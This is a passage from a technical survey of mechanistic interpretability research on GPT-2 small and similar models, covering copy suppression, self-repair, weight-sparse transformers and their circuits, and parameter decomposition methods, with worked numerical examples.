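*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that head 10.7, one of the two heads that lower the logit of the right name in the indirect-object task, is useful on ordinary text. Earlier layers often predict that a word already in the text will recur. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This usually prevents a mistake, but in the indirect-object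 task the repeated word is the right answer, so the same mechanism makes the right answer less likely.

Part of the evidence comes directly from the weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens that the head suppresses most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression, keeping only what lowered the prediction of the token the head was attending to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. On OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data, this preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the predictions, measured by KL divergence. The explanation does not cover exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much, but it was the first to describe the main role of a part of GPT-2 small across the full range of its training text.

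Heads that react to other heads make ablation misleading. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Suppose that a name mover adds 3 to the logit of "Anna" and a negative head responds by subtracting 1. Without the name mover, the negative head has nothing to suppress and subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 2. If a backup head then adds 1.5, the logit falls by only 0.5. This compensation by later parts is called self-repair. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of it in the indirect-object task to the two negative heads. Backup heads account for much of the rest. They normally attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, and attend to it more when the copy is missing.

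Self-repair also occurs outside such narrow tasks. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of individual heads in several models, including GPT-2 small, on a broad sample of text. Later parts of the model often made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

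Rushing and Nanda trace possibly 30% of the effect to layer normalisation, which has no weights devoted to backing anything up. It divides the stream by a scale S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything else counts for more. If DE is the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit and its replacement contributes nothing, the logit changes by

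(S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × DE

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

A search that keeps only helpful parts will discard negative heads and return a circuit that performs well but misdescribes the model.

### Neurons and whole layers

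Some researchers have started from the model's components instead of from a task. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, guessed that neurons that reappear each time the model is trained would be easier to interpret. They compared five versions of GPT-2 small that other researchers, not OpenAI, had trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one version, they looked for the neuron in each other version whose activity correlated with it best over 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if these correlations exceeded a baseline from random mixtures of neurons by more than 0.5 on average.

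Only about 1,500 of the 36,864 neurons (4.16%) passed. These usually have clear meanings. Some respond to words that begin with a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current token, and some to medical text. Others are easier to understand from their effects, such as making all years less likely, or switching an attention head off by drawing its attention to the first token of the text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that such neurons emerge early in training and tend to persist, and that ablating them affects the model's predictions. The method explains little about the other 96%.

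In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tries to explain the whole of the last MLP layer. He names 27 of its 3,072 neurons and arranges them as a short program. Seven "consensus" neurons are active on most ordinary text. The layer raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average when none of the seven is active, and lowers it by 0.020 when all of them are. Another neuron is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, often fragments of words, and marks what Balogh calls the exception path. On that path, one group of neurons favours common words such as "the", a second suppresses wrong candidates and a third detects paragraph and clause boundaries.

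This falls far short of explaining the layer. Balogh leaves about 3,040 neurons as an entangled remainder that holds most of the content. The named groups and the remainder add up exactly to the layer's output, but so would any division of the neurons. Removing all 20 neurons of the exception path raises perplexity by only 2.1%, and removing the one that marks the path changes it by less than 0.1%. Balogh therefore describes the program as a readout of what the layer is doing, not as its cause. On a looser definition of "active", most of the named neurons are about equally active whether or not the marker neuron is. The work is a preprint by a single author, who tested one model on Wikipedia text and found nothing similar in the other eleven layers. Others therefore still need to confirm the groups and their labels.

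The bottom of the network should be easier to explain, because no information has yet moved between positions when layer 0 begins. Manual reverse engineering from the weights alone has made some progress there. About 55 of the residual stream's 768 coordinates carry most of the information about position, as a straight line plus waves that repeat every half context window. Most of the others carry information about the token. Researchers can therefore split an attention score into terms for position and token identity, and see that many heads in layer 0 favour recent positions. But the terms do not add up exactly to the score, because layer normalisation rescales position and token information together.

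### Removing layer normalisation

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed this obstacle in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the scale that normalisation computes for each token with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they changed one place at a time and trained the model briefly after each change. GPT-2 small needed 300 training steps in all. Its final loss on OpenWebText was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation.

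The sum of contributions to the logits is now exact. In the original model, researchers usually estimate a head's direct effect by treating the scale as fixed, and Baroni and colleagues found that the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average effect. In the new model, the error is zero. A popular shortcut for path patching and similar experiments uses gradients to estimate the effect of a replacement. It did not become more accurate, so other nonlinear steps must be responsible for its errors.

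The new model also behaves a little differently from the original, in that it is overconfident. In the larger GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues found that neurons that regulate confidence through the final normalisation had stopped working altogether. Fully explaining the simplified model would be a large step, but researchers would still have to show which parts of the explanation hold for the original.

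### How much of the model this covers

The circuits for indirect objects, years and days together include 32 of the 144 heads. Only one of these, head 10.7, has an explanation that its discoverers scored across ordinary text. Five of the twelve MLP layers appear in the circuits for years and days, but the studies mostly show what effect a whole layer has, not how it produces that effect. None of the three studies reports what share of ordinary text its circuit affects. That share is probably small, since each studied a few sentence patterns, chosen partly because the answer is a single token and easy to score. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) tested its circuit on more natural sentences and found a smaller effect there.

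Finding more circuits would raise these counts, and that is getting easier. *MechRL* (2026) trained one search program to find circuits for twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small. But such a program only returns a list of parts, and someone still has to work out what each part does.

The circuits also overlap, which is the larger difficulty. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 signal a repeated name in one circuit and pass on the start year in another. Head 9.1 also passes on the start year, and it turns Monday into Tuesday. Each description may be correct for the sentences it covers, but none lets us predict what the head will do on a new sentence. Descriptions of the same behaviour can also disagree. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* locates negation in heads in the middle layers, whereas *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) finds that the last four layers handle it when the model classifies sentiment.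 Either "negation" covers two mechanisms or one of the accounts is incomplete.

Copy suppression is a single mechanism that can replace several such descriptions. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct name in indirect-object sentences and of the correct continuation in repeated text, and it interferes with predicting the next day. Copy suppression explains the first two effects and may explain the third. McDougall and colleagues were able to read the mechanism from the weights and test it on ordinary text. Nobody has done the same for the other 143 heads, and even less of the MLP layers, which have twice as many weights as the heads, has been explained. Partly for this reason, some researchers now prefer to decompose all 72 weight matrices in the layers at once, without choosing a task first.

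## The view that a sparser model should be trained and strict metrics climbed

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao measures the field's progress since 2022 against the indirect-object circuit, which has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's team at OpenAI got smaller circuits by training a new kind of model with far fewer connections from the start. Gao reports that these models can do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons.

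Gao thinks researchers can make progress towards full understanding without first defining it precisely. Nobody has a precise definition of artificial general intelligence, yet AI developers have improved their models quickly by raising scores on imperfect tests. Gao proposes doing the same with causal scrubbing or a successor to it, and with tests that run a model on activations simulated from written explanations. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions anyone has thought of.

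A test on which every method scores zero can't show which method is better, so researchers have to begin with weaker tests and move to stricter ones as scores rise. When they find a flaw in a test, they replace it. Gao thinks incentives discourage stricter tests, because an equally good explanation scores lower on them and few people want to publish a lower number. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

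Gao thinks researchers could get to an interpretable GPT-1 by designing good metrics and steadily improving their scores. Studying that model might reveal patterns that recur throughout it, which would make it easier to build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao calls this a big bet and accepts that full understanding might be impossible, as some critics believe.

This view leaves the definition of full understanding for later, which is reasonable while every method fails the hardest tests. But for now researchers use weaker tests to judge which methods look promising, so it matters a great deal whether flawed methods can pass them.

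### Training a model with few connections

The method comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers, which are trained so that nearly all their weights are zero. If superposition is the right account of ordinary models, each one is a compressed approximation of a much larger network with few connections. Gao and colleagues try to train something closer to that larger network directly.

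Their models follow the design of GPT-2 with some changes. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 channels, and they are trained on Python code written by other language models. After each training step, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and usually falls to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

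A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again. Suppose the program keeps the two weights largest in magnitude out of 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. It sets the last two to zero, but the next training step still updates all four. If that step moves the third weight from 0 to 0.6, that weight replaces the −0.5, which is set to zero. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

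A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of channels. Sparse weights should also remove interference weights, connections that do nothing useful and exist only because several features share the same directions. A short note from the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, gives this as the method's main advantage and describes having to train a new model as a downside the team accepts to get clean circuits.

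Two of the changes make it easier for the model to work with sparse weights. The program zeroes about three quarters of the activations at many points in the model, which improves the results up to a point. The model also has one dense table of which token tends to follow which, like the one in the 2021 framework. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the rest of the model doesn't have to memorise the pairs.

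### Cutting out the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. They then looked for the smallest part of the model that can do each task.

They divide the model into nodes, which are single neurons, single attention channels, and single points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node i gets a number τᵢ, and the program keeps the node if τᵢ is positive. Otherwise it fixes the node at its average activation over the training text. It then adjusts these numbers to minimise

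task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ sets the price of a node. A choice between keeping and removing has no slope to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. At the end, it searches for the number of nodes that just reaches the target loss of 0.15.

Circuits in a sparse model have about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicts Python equally well. Removing only the circuit for a task badly damages the model's performance on that task.

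With the total number of weights fixed, making more of them zero shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Recording the position of each nonzero weight takes roughly as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the total number of weights, so doubling the total gives training about one more bit of choice for each nonzero weight. Training for longer improves the predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

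The gains from size have so far stopped well below the size of large models. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because AI chips are built for dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 does about 16 times as much arithmetic per second in its dense matrix units as in the rest of the chip, and scattered nonzero weights use those units poorly.

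If that ratio held, an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1 would cost as much as several hundred ordinary GPT-1s. A large AI company could probably afford this, since GPT-1 is so small, and keeping the model interpretable at that size looks like the more serious obstacle. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists both problems. Some newer work also uses small models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a model with 5 layers and a stream of 256 numbers as a test case for interpretability methods. It was trained on simple stories, and its neurons pick out surface patterns of syntax, the states of characters and basic storytelling conventions. It does not capture world knowledge or links across long stretches of text, and a full explanation of GPT-1 would have to cover both.

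### How one model closes a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One of the sparse models does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges. The opening mark arrives together with a bracket, as the single token (" or ('. The computation then has four steps, which OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also sets out in plain language:

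1. The embedding of (" writes to one channel of the stream, and the embedding of (' writes to another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn these into two new signals. The detector, in channel 985, is positive for both kinds of mark. The type signal, in channel 460, is positive for (" and negative for ('.
3. Much later, in layer 10, a single attention head uses the detector as its key and the type signal as its value. Its query at the final token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the place where the detector is high, which is the opening mark.
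4. The head copies the type signal to the final token. A positive value makes the closing token ") more likely, and a negative value does the same for ').

The text inside the string barely affects the head's output. Suppose the attention score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The softmax gives the opening mark a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%. If the type signal is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95.

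This explanation is far more detailed than anything in the indirect-object circuit, where the smallest part is a whole head. It includes the MLP step, and every connection fits in one diagram. Gao and colleagues also tested one of the nodes on ordinary code and found that its value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node because it was unusually clear, and some other nodes in the circuit respond to several things.

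The explanation covers the task more fully than it covers the individual parts. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. Treating the query as constant is also a simplification. Holding it constant on all the training text does about 18% as much damage as removing the head's output, so its variation has some use outside this task.

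Studying a second circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two, led to a correct prediction about the model's mistakes. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens up to that point, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. In a simplified case, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than a single open bracket gives among 10. The model should therefore close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it does. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment cause the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability also make mistakes on the long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

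The surrounding connections are much harder to follow here. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

### The rest of the model

Gao and colleagues hand-picked the circuits they studied because they seemed simple. An interpretable GPT-1 would need to be equally clear throughout, but Gao and colleagues concede that randomly chosen neurons and connections are much less clear than those in the selected circuits.

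*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* put numbers on this in July 2026. It sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models and set each one to zero to find the tokens whose predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the program removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then only where it applied. A good rule makes the first removal almost harmless and the second almost as damaging as removing the weight altogether. A weight passed if its best rule kept working on ten fresh samples of text:

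| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 15.0% |
| Smaller sparse model (children's stories) | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design (children's stories) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed in the sparse models. Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model failed. Some of them may have a simple role that the rules could not express, since the rules were based only on particular tokens and their neighbours. For the weights that passed, the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

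The circuits also fail causal scrubbing, the stricter test that Gao wants to reach. Gao and colleagues partially checked whether activations with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. This worked for some tasks but not others. In the bracket circuit, for example, one node has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. In early experiments, the team also replaced the values of irrelevant nodes with values sampled from ordinary text, and circuits found this test much harder to pass than replacement with averages. Gao and colleagues defend averages as a reasonable compromise because unnatural values should usually hurt a circuit's score rather than help it.

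*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) seems to weaken that defence. It repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple stories, and sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsensical task that the model had no reason to have learned. The task was to predict "when" after text like "when rita went to the woods," and "is" if the name was male. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.

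Pruning can also change how a model does a real task. In one pronoun circuit, the original head attended strongly to the name, whereas the pruned head attended equally to every token and relied on values that were large only at names. Another task was to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences whose two names had different genders. A circuit can succeed on these by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, but this rule fails when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these had found only the opposite-gender rule.

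Drori set the nodes left out of a circuit to zero instead of their averages because this made the circuits smaller, but suspects that averages would have been more faithful. Using averages would also have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. So although the results show that a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence about the model it came from, they don't show that the quotation-mark circuit is wrong, especially as Gao and colleagues checked its nodes by hand. Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training, and would choose a better test of faithfulness before checking again whether sparse models have smaller circuits.

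### A new model or an explanation of GPT-1

If all of this eventually worked, researchers would understand a model that predicts text as well as GPT-1, but they would understand the weights OpenAI released in 2018 no better than before. Gao acknowledges in a footnote that building a clearer model makes it harder to compare its circuits with earlier ones, and guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models.

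There is some evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. They predict the same tokens well or badly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting weights, and both do worse on long lists. But similar predictions don't guarantee similar parts. Gurnee and colleagues compared retrained versions of GPT-2 small and found that few neurons in one had close counterparts in the others. Researchers could still use a sparse, interpretable GPT-1 to learn which algorithms to look for in the original, but they would then have to find them there.

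Gao and colleagues' answer is to train the sparse model alongside a finished dense one and tie the two together with bridges. A bridge sits before each attention step and each MLP step. Its encoder translates the dense model's stream into the sparse model's, and its decoder translates back. Training rewards accurate translation, and it also rewards hybrids of the two models that predict the same text as the dense one. For instance, the program runs the dense model up to step i, translates its stream hᵢ, and lets the sparse model finish. The penalty is

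KL(dense model's predictions, sparse steps from i onwards applied to encoderᵢ(hᵢ))

A second penalty applies to the reverse switch, from sparse to dense. If the sparse model matched the dense one at every step, a hybrid could switch between them any number of times. Training only covers hybrids with a single switch, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every step. GPT-1 has 24 attention and MLP steps, which would allow almost 17 million combinations.

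Gao and colleagues tested bridges on a four-layer dense Python model. They found a channel in the sparse model that carries the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they edited a channel that marks lines beginning with words like "while", which should end in a colon. The edit made the dense model more likely to add a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

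The experiment shows that a feature found in the sparse model can have a matching direction in the dense one, and that the direction affects the output. It does not show that the dense model computes the feature or uses it through the same circuit. The experiment also covers only two hand-picked features in a four-layer model, which is much smaller than GPT-1, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. For larger models, they suggest bridging only a narrow range of text, which would take less compute but be less complete.

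A different approach is to make a finished model sparser. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this to the attention in GPT-2 small in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They gave every possible link between two tokens a gate that is open or shut, and trained the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss near 3.50, compared with 3.48 originally. Only 0.22% of the links stayed active, or fewer than one per token in each head. Across the models and tasks they tested, circuits needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between parts.

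This stays much closer to the original than training from scratch does, but the extra training changes the weights and leaves the MLP neurons as hard to interpret as before. The sequences were only 64 tokens long, a sixteenth of what GPT-2 small can process. Even the small rise in loss could mean a large drop in compute recovered.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the existing weights of GPT-2 small sparsely, by approximating each matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A, paired with the matching row of B, reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, much like a neuron in a sparse model. When they replaced one MLP matrix, the result needed fewer connections for the same tasks than rival methods at the same loss. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at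 once, counting each layer's query, key and value matrices as one. Errors then accumulated from layer to layer, so they had to retrain the nonzero entries to predict text. After this retraining, the product AB is no longer simply the closest sparse match to GPT-2's own weights.

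## The view that the existing weights should be decomposed

Parameter decomposition leaves a trained model's weights as they are and tries to write them as a sum of simple parts that each do one job. Any matrix can be written as a sum of other matrices in infinitely many ways, so the method needs rules for which sums count as explanations.

The argument for decomposing the weights is that they, together with the nonlinear steps between them, carry out the model's computations, while activations are the results. Braun and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere, contrast their approach with the transcoder, a second network trained to imitate a layer using a few learned features at a time. A transcoder is usually much wider than the layer, so it can produce the same outputs through a computation the layer could not perform. Someone who finds a feature in it still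 doesn't know which of the model's weights to change, or whether the explanation will hold on other kinds of text. Splitting the original weights into parts avoids this problem, because any combination of the parts is a set of weights that the same model could run with.

The approach assumes that many of a model's weights have no effect on its output for any given input, because there would be no separate parts to find if every weight mattered every time. A weight has no effect if it acts on a direction that the current activations do not contain, or if it feeds a neuron whose output is zero.

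### Four demands on the parts

Braun and colleagues want a decomposition in which:

- the parts add up to the model's weights;
- few parts matter on any one input;
- the parts that do not matter on an input can go in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output;
- each part is as simple as possible.

The first demand rules out a substitute that behaves like the model but works differently. Without the last, the whole model would count as a single part, and no decomposition would be needed.

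The third is much stricter than requiring that all the unneeded parts can be removed at once. Suppose one part adds 3 to the logit of "Anna" and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unneeded under the weaker test. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, so both parts matter under the stricter test.

The strict version also rules out a decomposition that is just a giant lookup table. Such a table would have one part for each text in the training data. Each part would reproduce the model's output on its own text and be marked as unneeded on all others. One could build this table without looking inside the model. It fails once the parts for other texts are allowed to stay switched on, because they disturb the output.

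Braun and colleagues want this property mainly so that researchers can combine explanations of the model on single texts into explanations of whole behaviours, and eventually of the whole model. If one set of parts explains the model on one text and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still work on both.

### Three versions of the method

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from January 2025, made every part as large as the whole network. On each input it estimated how much each part contributed and kept the top few. This is impractical for a language model, since a thousand parts would take a thousand times the model's memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from June 2025, used much smaller parts, trained a network to predict which of them mattered, and tested those predictions with random ablations. Both methods were mainly for toy models. Adversarial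 parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues published in May 2026, added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible and was the first version to decompose the layers of a complete language model.

Its basic unit is the subcomponent, a rank-one piece of a weight matrix. A rank-one piece reads a single direction v and writes a single direction u. If v is (3, 0) and u is (1, 2), the input (1, 5) gives a reading of 3, and the piece writes (3, 6). The input (0, 5) gives a reading of 0, so the piece writes nothing. A matrix W is then

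W = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ

where Δ is whatever the pieces fail to capture. Including it makes the sum exact. The number of pieces can exceed the number of rows or columns in the matrix, so that the method can separate jobs that the model has stored in superposition.

A second network reads the model's activations and gives every piece a causal importance gᵢ between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means that the piece should be removable there, and 1 means that it should not. To test these judgements, the program replaces W with

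W′ = Σᵢ mᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ + sΔ, where gᵢ ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

The numbers mᵢ are masks that set the strength of each piece. A piece with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full. The remainder Δ always counts as unneeded.

Nobody can test every permitted setting, because even if each unneeded piece were only on or off, 10,000 of them would allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The program therefore samples in two ways. Stochastic sampling draws each mask at random from its permitted range. For example, a piece with importance 0.2 and a random draw of 0.5 gets a strength of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Adversarial sampling starts from some setting and repeatedly adjusts the masks to make the predictions worse. Random draws put unneeded pieces at about half strength on average and will seldom produce a rare harmful combination, so the adversarial search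 looks for one directly.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL(model's predictions, predictions with W′), masks chosen to do damage |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The same divergence, masks drawn at random |
| Importance | Σᵢ gᵢᵖ, averaged over tokens |
| Frequency | Σᵢ gᵢᵖ × log₂(1 + Fᵢ), averaged over tokens |
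| Remainder | The mean squared entry of Δ |

The importance term keeps the number of needed pieces low by penalizing importance spread across several pieces more than the same total in one piece. With p = 0.5, four pieces of importance 0.25 give a penalty of 4 × 0.25^0.5 = 2, while one piece of importance 1 gives a penalty of 1.

In the frequency term, Fᵢ is the total of gᵢᵖ over the tokens in the batch. The term is included because a rank-one piece is not necessarily simple. Braun and colleagues saw pieces that did two unrelated jobs, one when the reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a piece reduces the penalty. If one piece is fully important on 6 tokens, the sum over those tokens is 6 × log₂7, or about 16.8. If two pieces each handle 3 of the tokens, the sum is 2 × 3 × log₂4 = 12. Braun and colleagues do not claim that this is the best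 measure of simplicity, and say that the field has no principled one.

### A four-layer model in 9,972 pieces

They applied the method to the 67-million-parameter model whose loss recovered and compute recovered differed so widely. It has four layers, with a residual stream and MLP layers as wide as those of GPT-2 small. They started with 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, mattered at any one token. The first layer used 3,709 subcomponents and the second used 848.

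Many pieces have a recognisable role. To check this on a larger scale, Braun and colleagues showed a language model several passages on which a piece mattered and one on which it did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, the pieces scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders. The decomposition also needed fewer active components than transcoders to reach the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective.

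Removing particular pieces from the original model gave more direct evidence. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 54.7%. Two MLP pieces contribute most to this prediction. Removing one lowers the probability to 15.8%, removing the other lowers it to 24.3%, and removing both lowers it to 4.6%. The model then ranks other closing marks, such as ")", above ">", so it still represents that something is open but no longer which kind of bracket it was.

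### Attention spread over several heads

The explanations of GPT-2 small described earlier treat a head as the smallest unit of attention. A subcomponent of an attention matrix can extend over all the heads in a layer, and most do. Braun and colleagues split each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of pieces. Take a query piece that reads direction r and writes u, and a key piece that reads r′ and writes u′. In head h, the pair adds

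(r · xᵢ) × (uₕ · u′ₕ) × (r′ · xⱼ)

to the score of token j as seen from token i, where x is the normalised stream and uₕ is the part of u that belongs to head h. This model marks position by rotating queries and keys, so the middle factor also depends on the distance between the two tokens. The second layer has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, which makes 720 pairs per head. The tables in the 2021 framework had about 2.5 billion entries each.

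One pair of query and key pieces produces most of the attention to recent tokens. The query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%, and the pair's contribution is largest at short distances, across several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces changed average attention very little. The heads seem to take different information from those tokens, which may be why the model uses several of them.

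The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text. Some heads attend to a boundary a few tokens back, and one attends much further back. A third behaviour links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there", mostly through two heads. It applies too broadly, so a late "is" can attend to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. Measured interaction strengths support the accounts of the second and third behaviours, but Braun and colleagues tested only the first by ablation.

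### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should change the model predictably. Braun and colleagues tested this on a piece in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with a multiple of the output direction for the token "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

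For comparison, Braun and colleagues fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit, near emoticons and in general text. With 10 examples, it had fewer near emoticons but more in general text. They chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to be used only for them, so the result shows that such an edit can work, but not that most behaviours would be as easy to change.

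### How much damage the worst removals do

The decomposition meets the third demand least well. Braun and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model while searching adversarially for harmful masks within the limits set by the causal importances. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

A uniform guess over this model's vocabulary, which ignores the text, has a divergence of at most about 10.8. By 160 steps, removing pieces that supposedly do not matter has made the predictions far worse than a uniform guess.

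Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be undesirable. In a model with superposition, unused pieces still pick up small amounts of interference. These amounts are normally random and do little harm, but a long enough search can align them so that they all push the output in the same direction. Requiring robustness to such a search could rule out a decomposition that anyone would accept as correct, and they give a toy case in which it does. With too little robustness, however, accounts of single texts can no longer be combined.

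They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest a practical standard, which is that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make, on the texts those people care about. They also think much higher robustness is achievable than they have reached.

The practical standard suits editing better than full understanding, because full understanding has to cover combinations of pieces that nobody has thought to try. But merging explanations of real texts may need much less than complete robustness, because it does not produce the worst possible combinations. Braun and colleagues do not know whether their decomposition is robust enough for such merging.

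### Two facts in GPT-2 small

The first attempts on GPT-2 small covered very little text. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the stochastic method to two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Three of these, in the first MLP layer, were each specific to one athlete. One responded to "obe", one to "Bryant" and one to "Woods".

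Suppressing the matching directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on other facts. For basketball, the full effect required suppressing a direction at both the player's first and last names. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had affected only the link from athlete to sport.

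Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts originate as early as the first MLP layer. The edit alone cannot establish this because, as they note, earlier research found that one can edit a fact somewhere the network does not store it.

A decomposition based on two sentences also leaves most of each piece undetermined. Suppose the second coordinate of the activations is zero throughout both sentences. A piece that reads the direction (3, 0) and one that reads (3, 100) then behave identically on those sentences, but the (3, 100) piece could badly distort the model's output on other text.

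### Decomposing only what a task uses

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, address this by training on two streams of text at once, one containing the target, such as a few prompts or one programming language, and one containing ordinary text. The adversarial search can remove the remainder Δ on the target text, so the rank-one pieces have to reproduce the model's behavior there without it, but Δ stays fully switched on for ordinary text. Training penalizes pieces whenever they matter on either stream, so it moves any mechanism needed only for ordinary text into Δ.

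They tested the method on the same four-layer model, targeting CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 pieces, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model made of only these pieces had a divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried.

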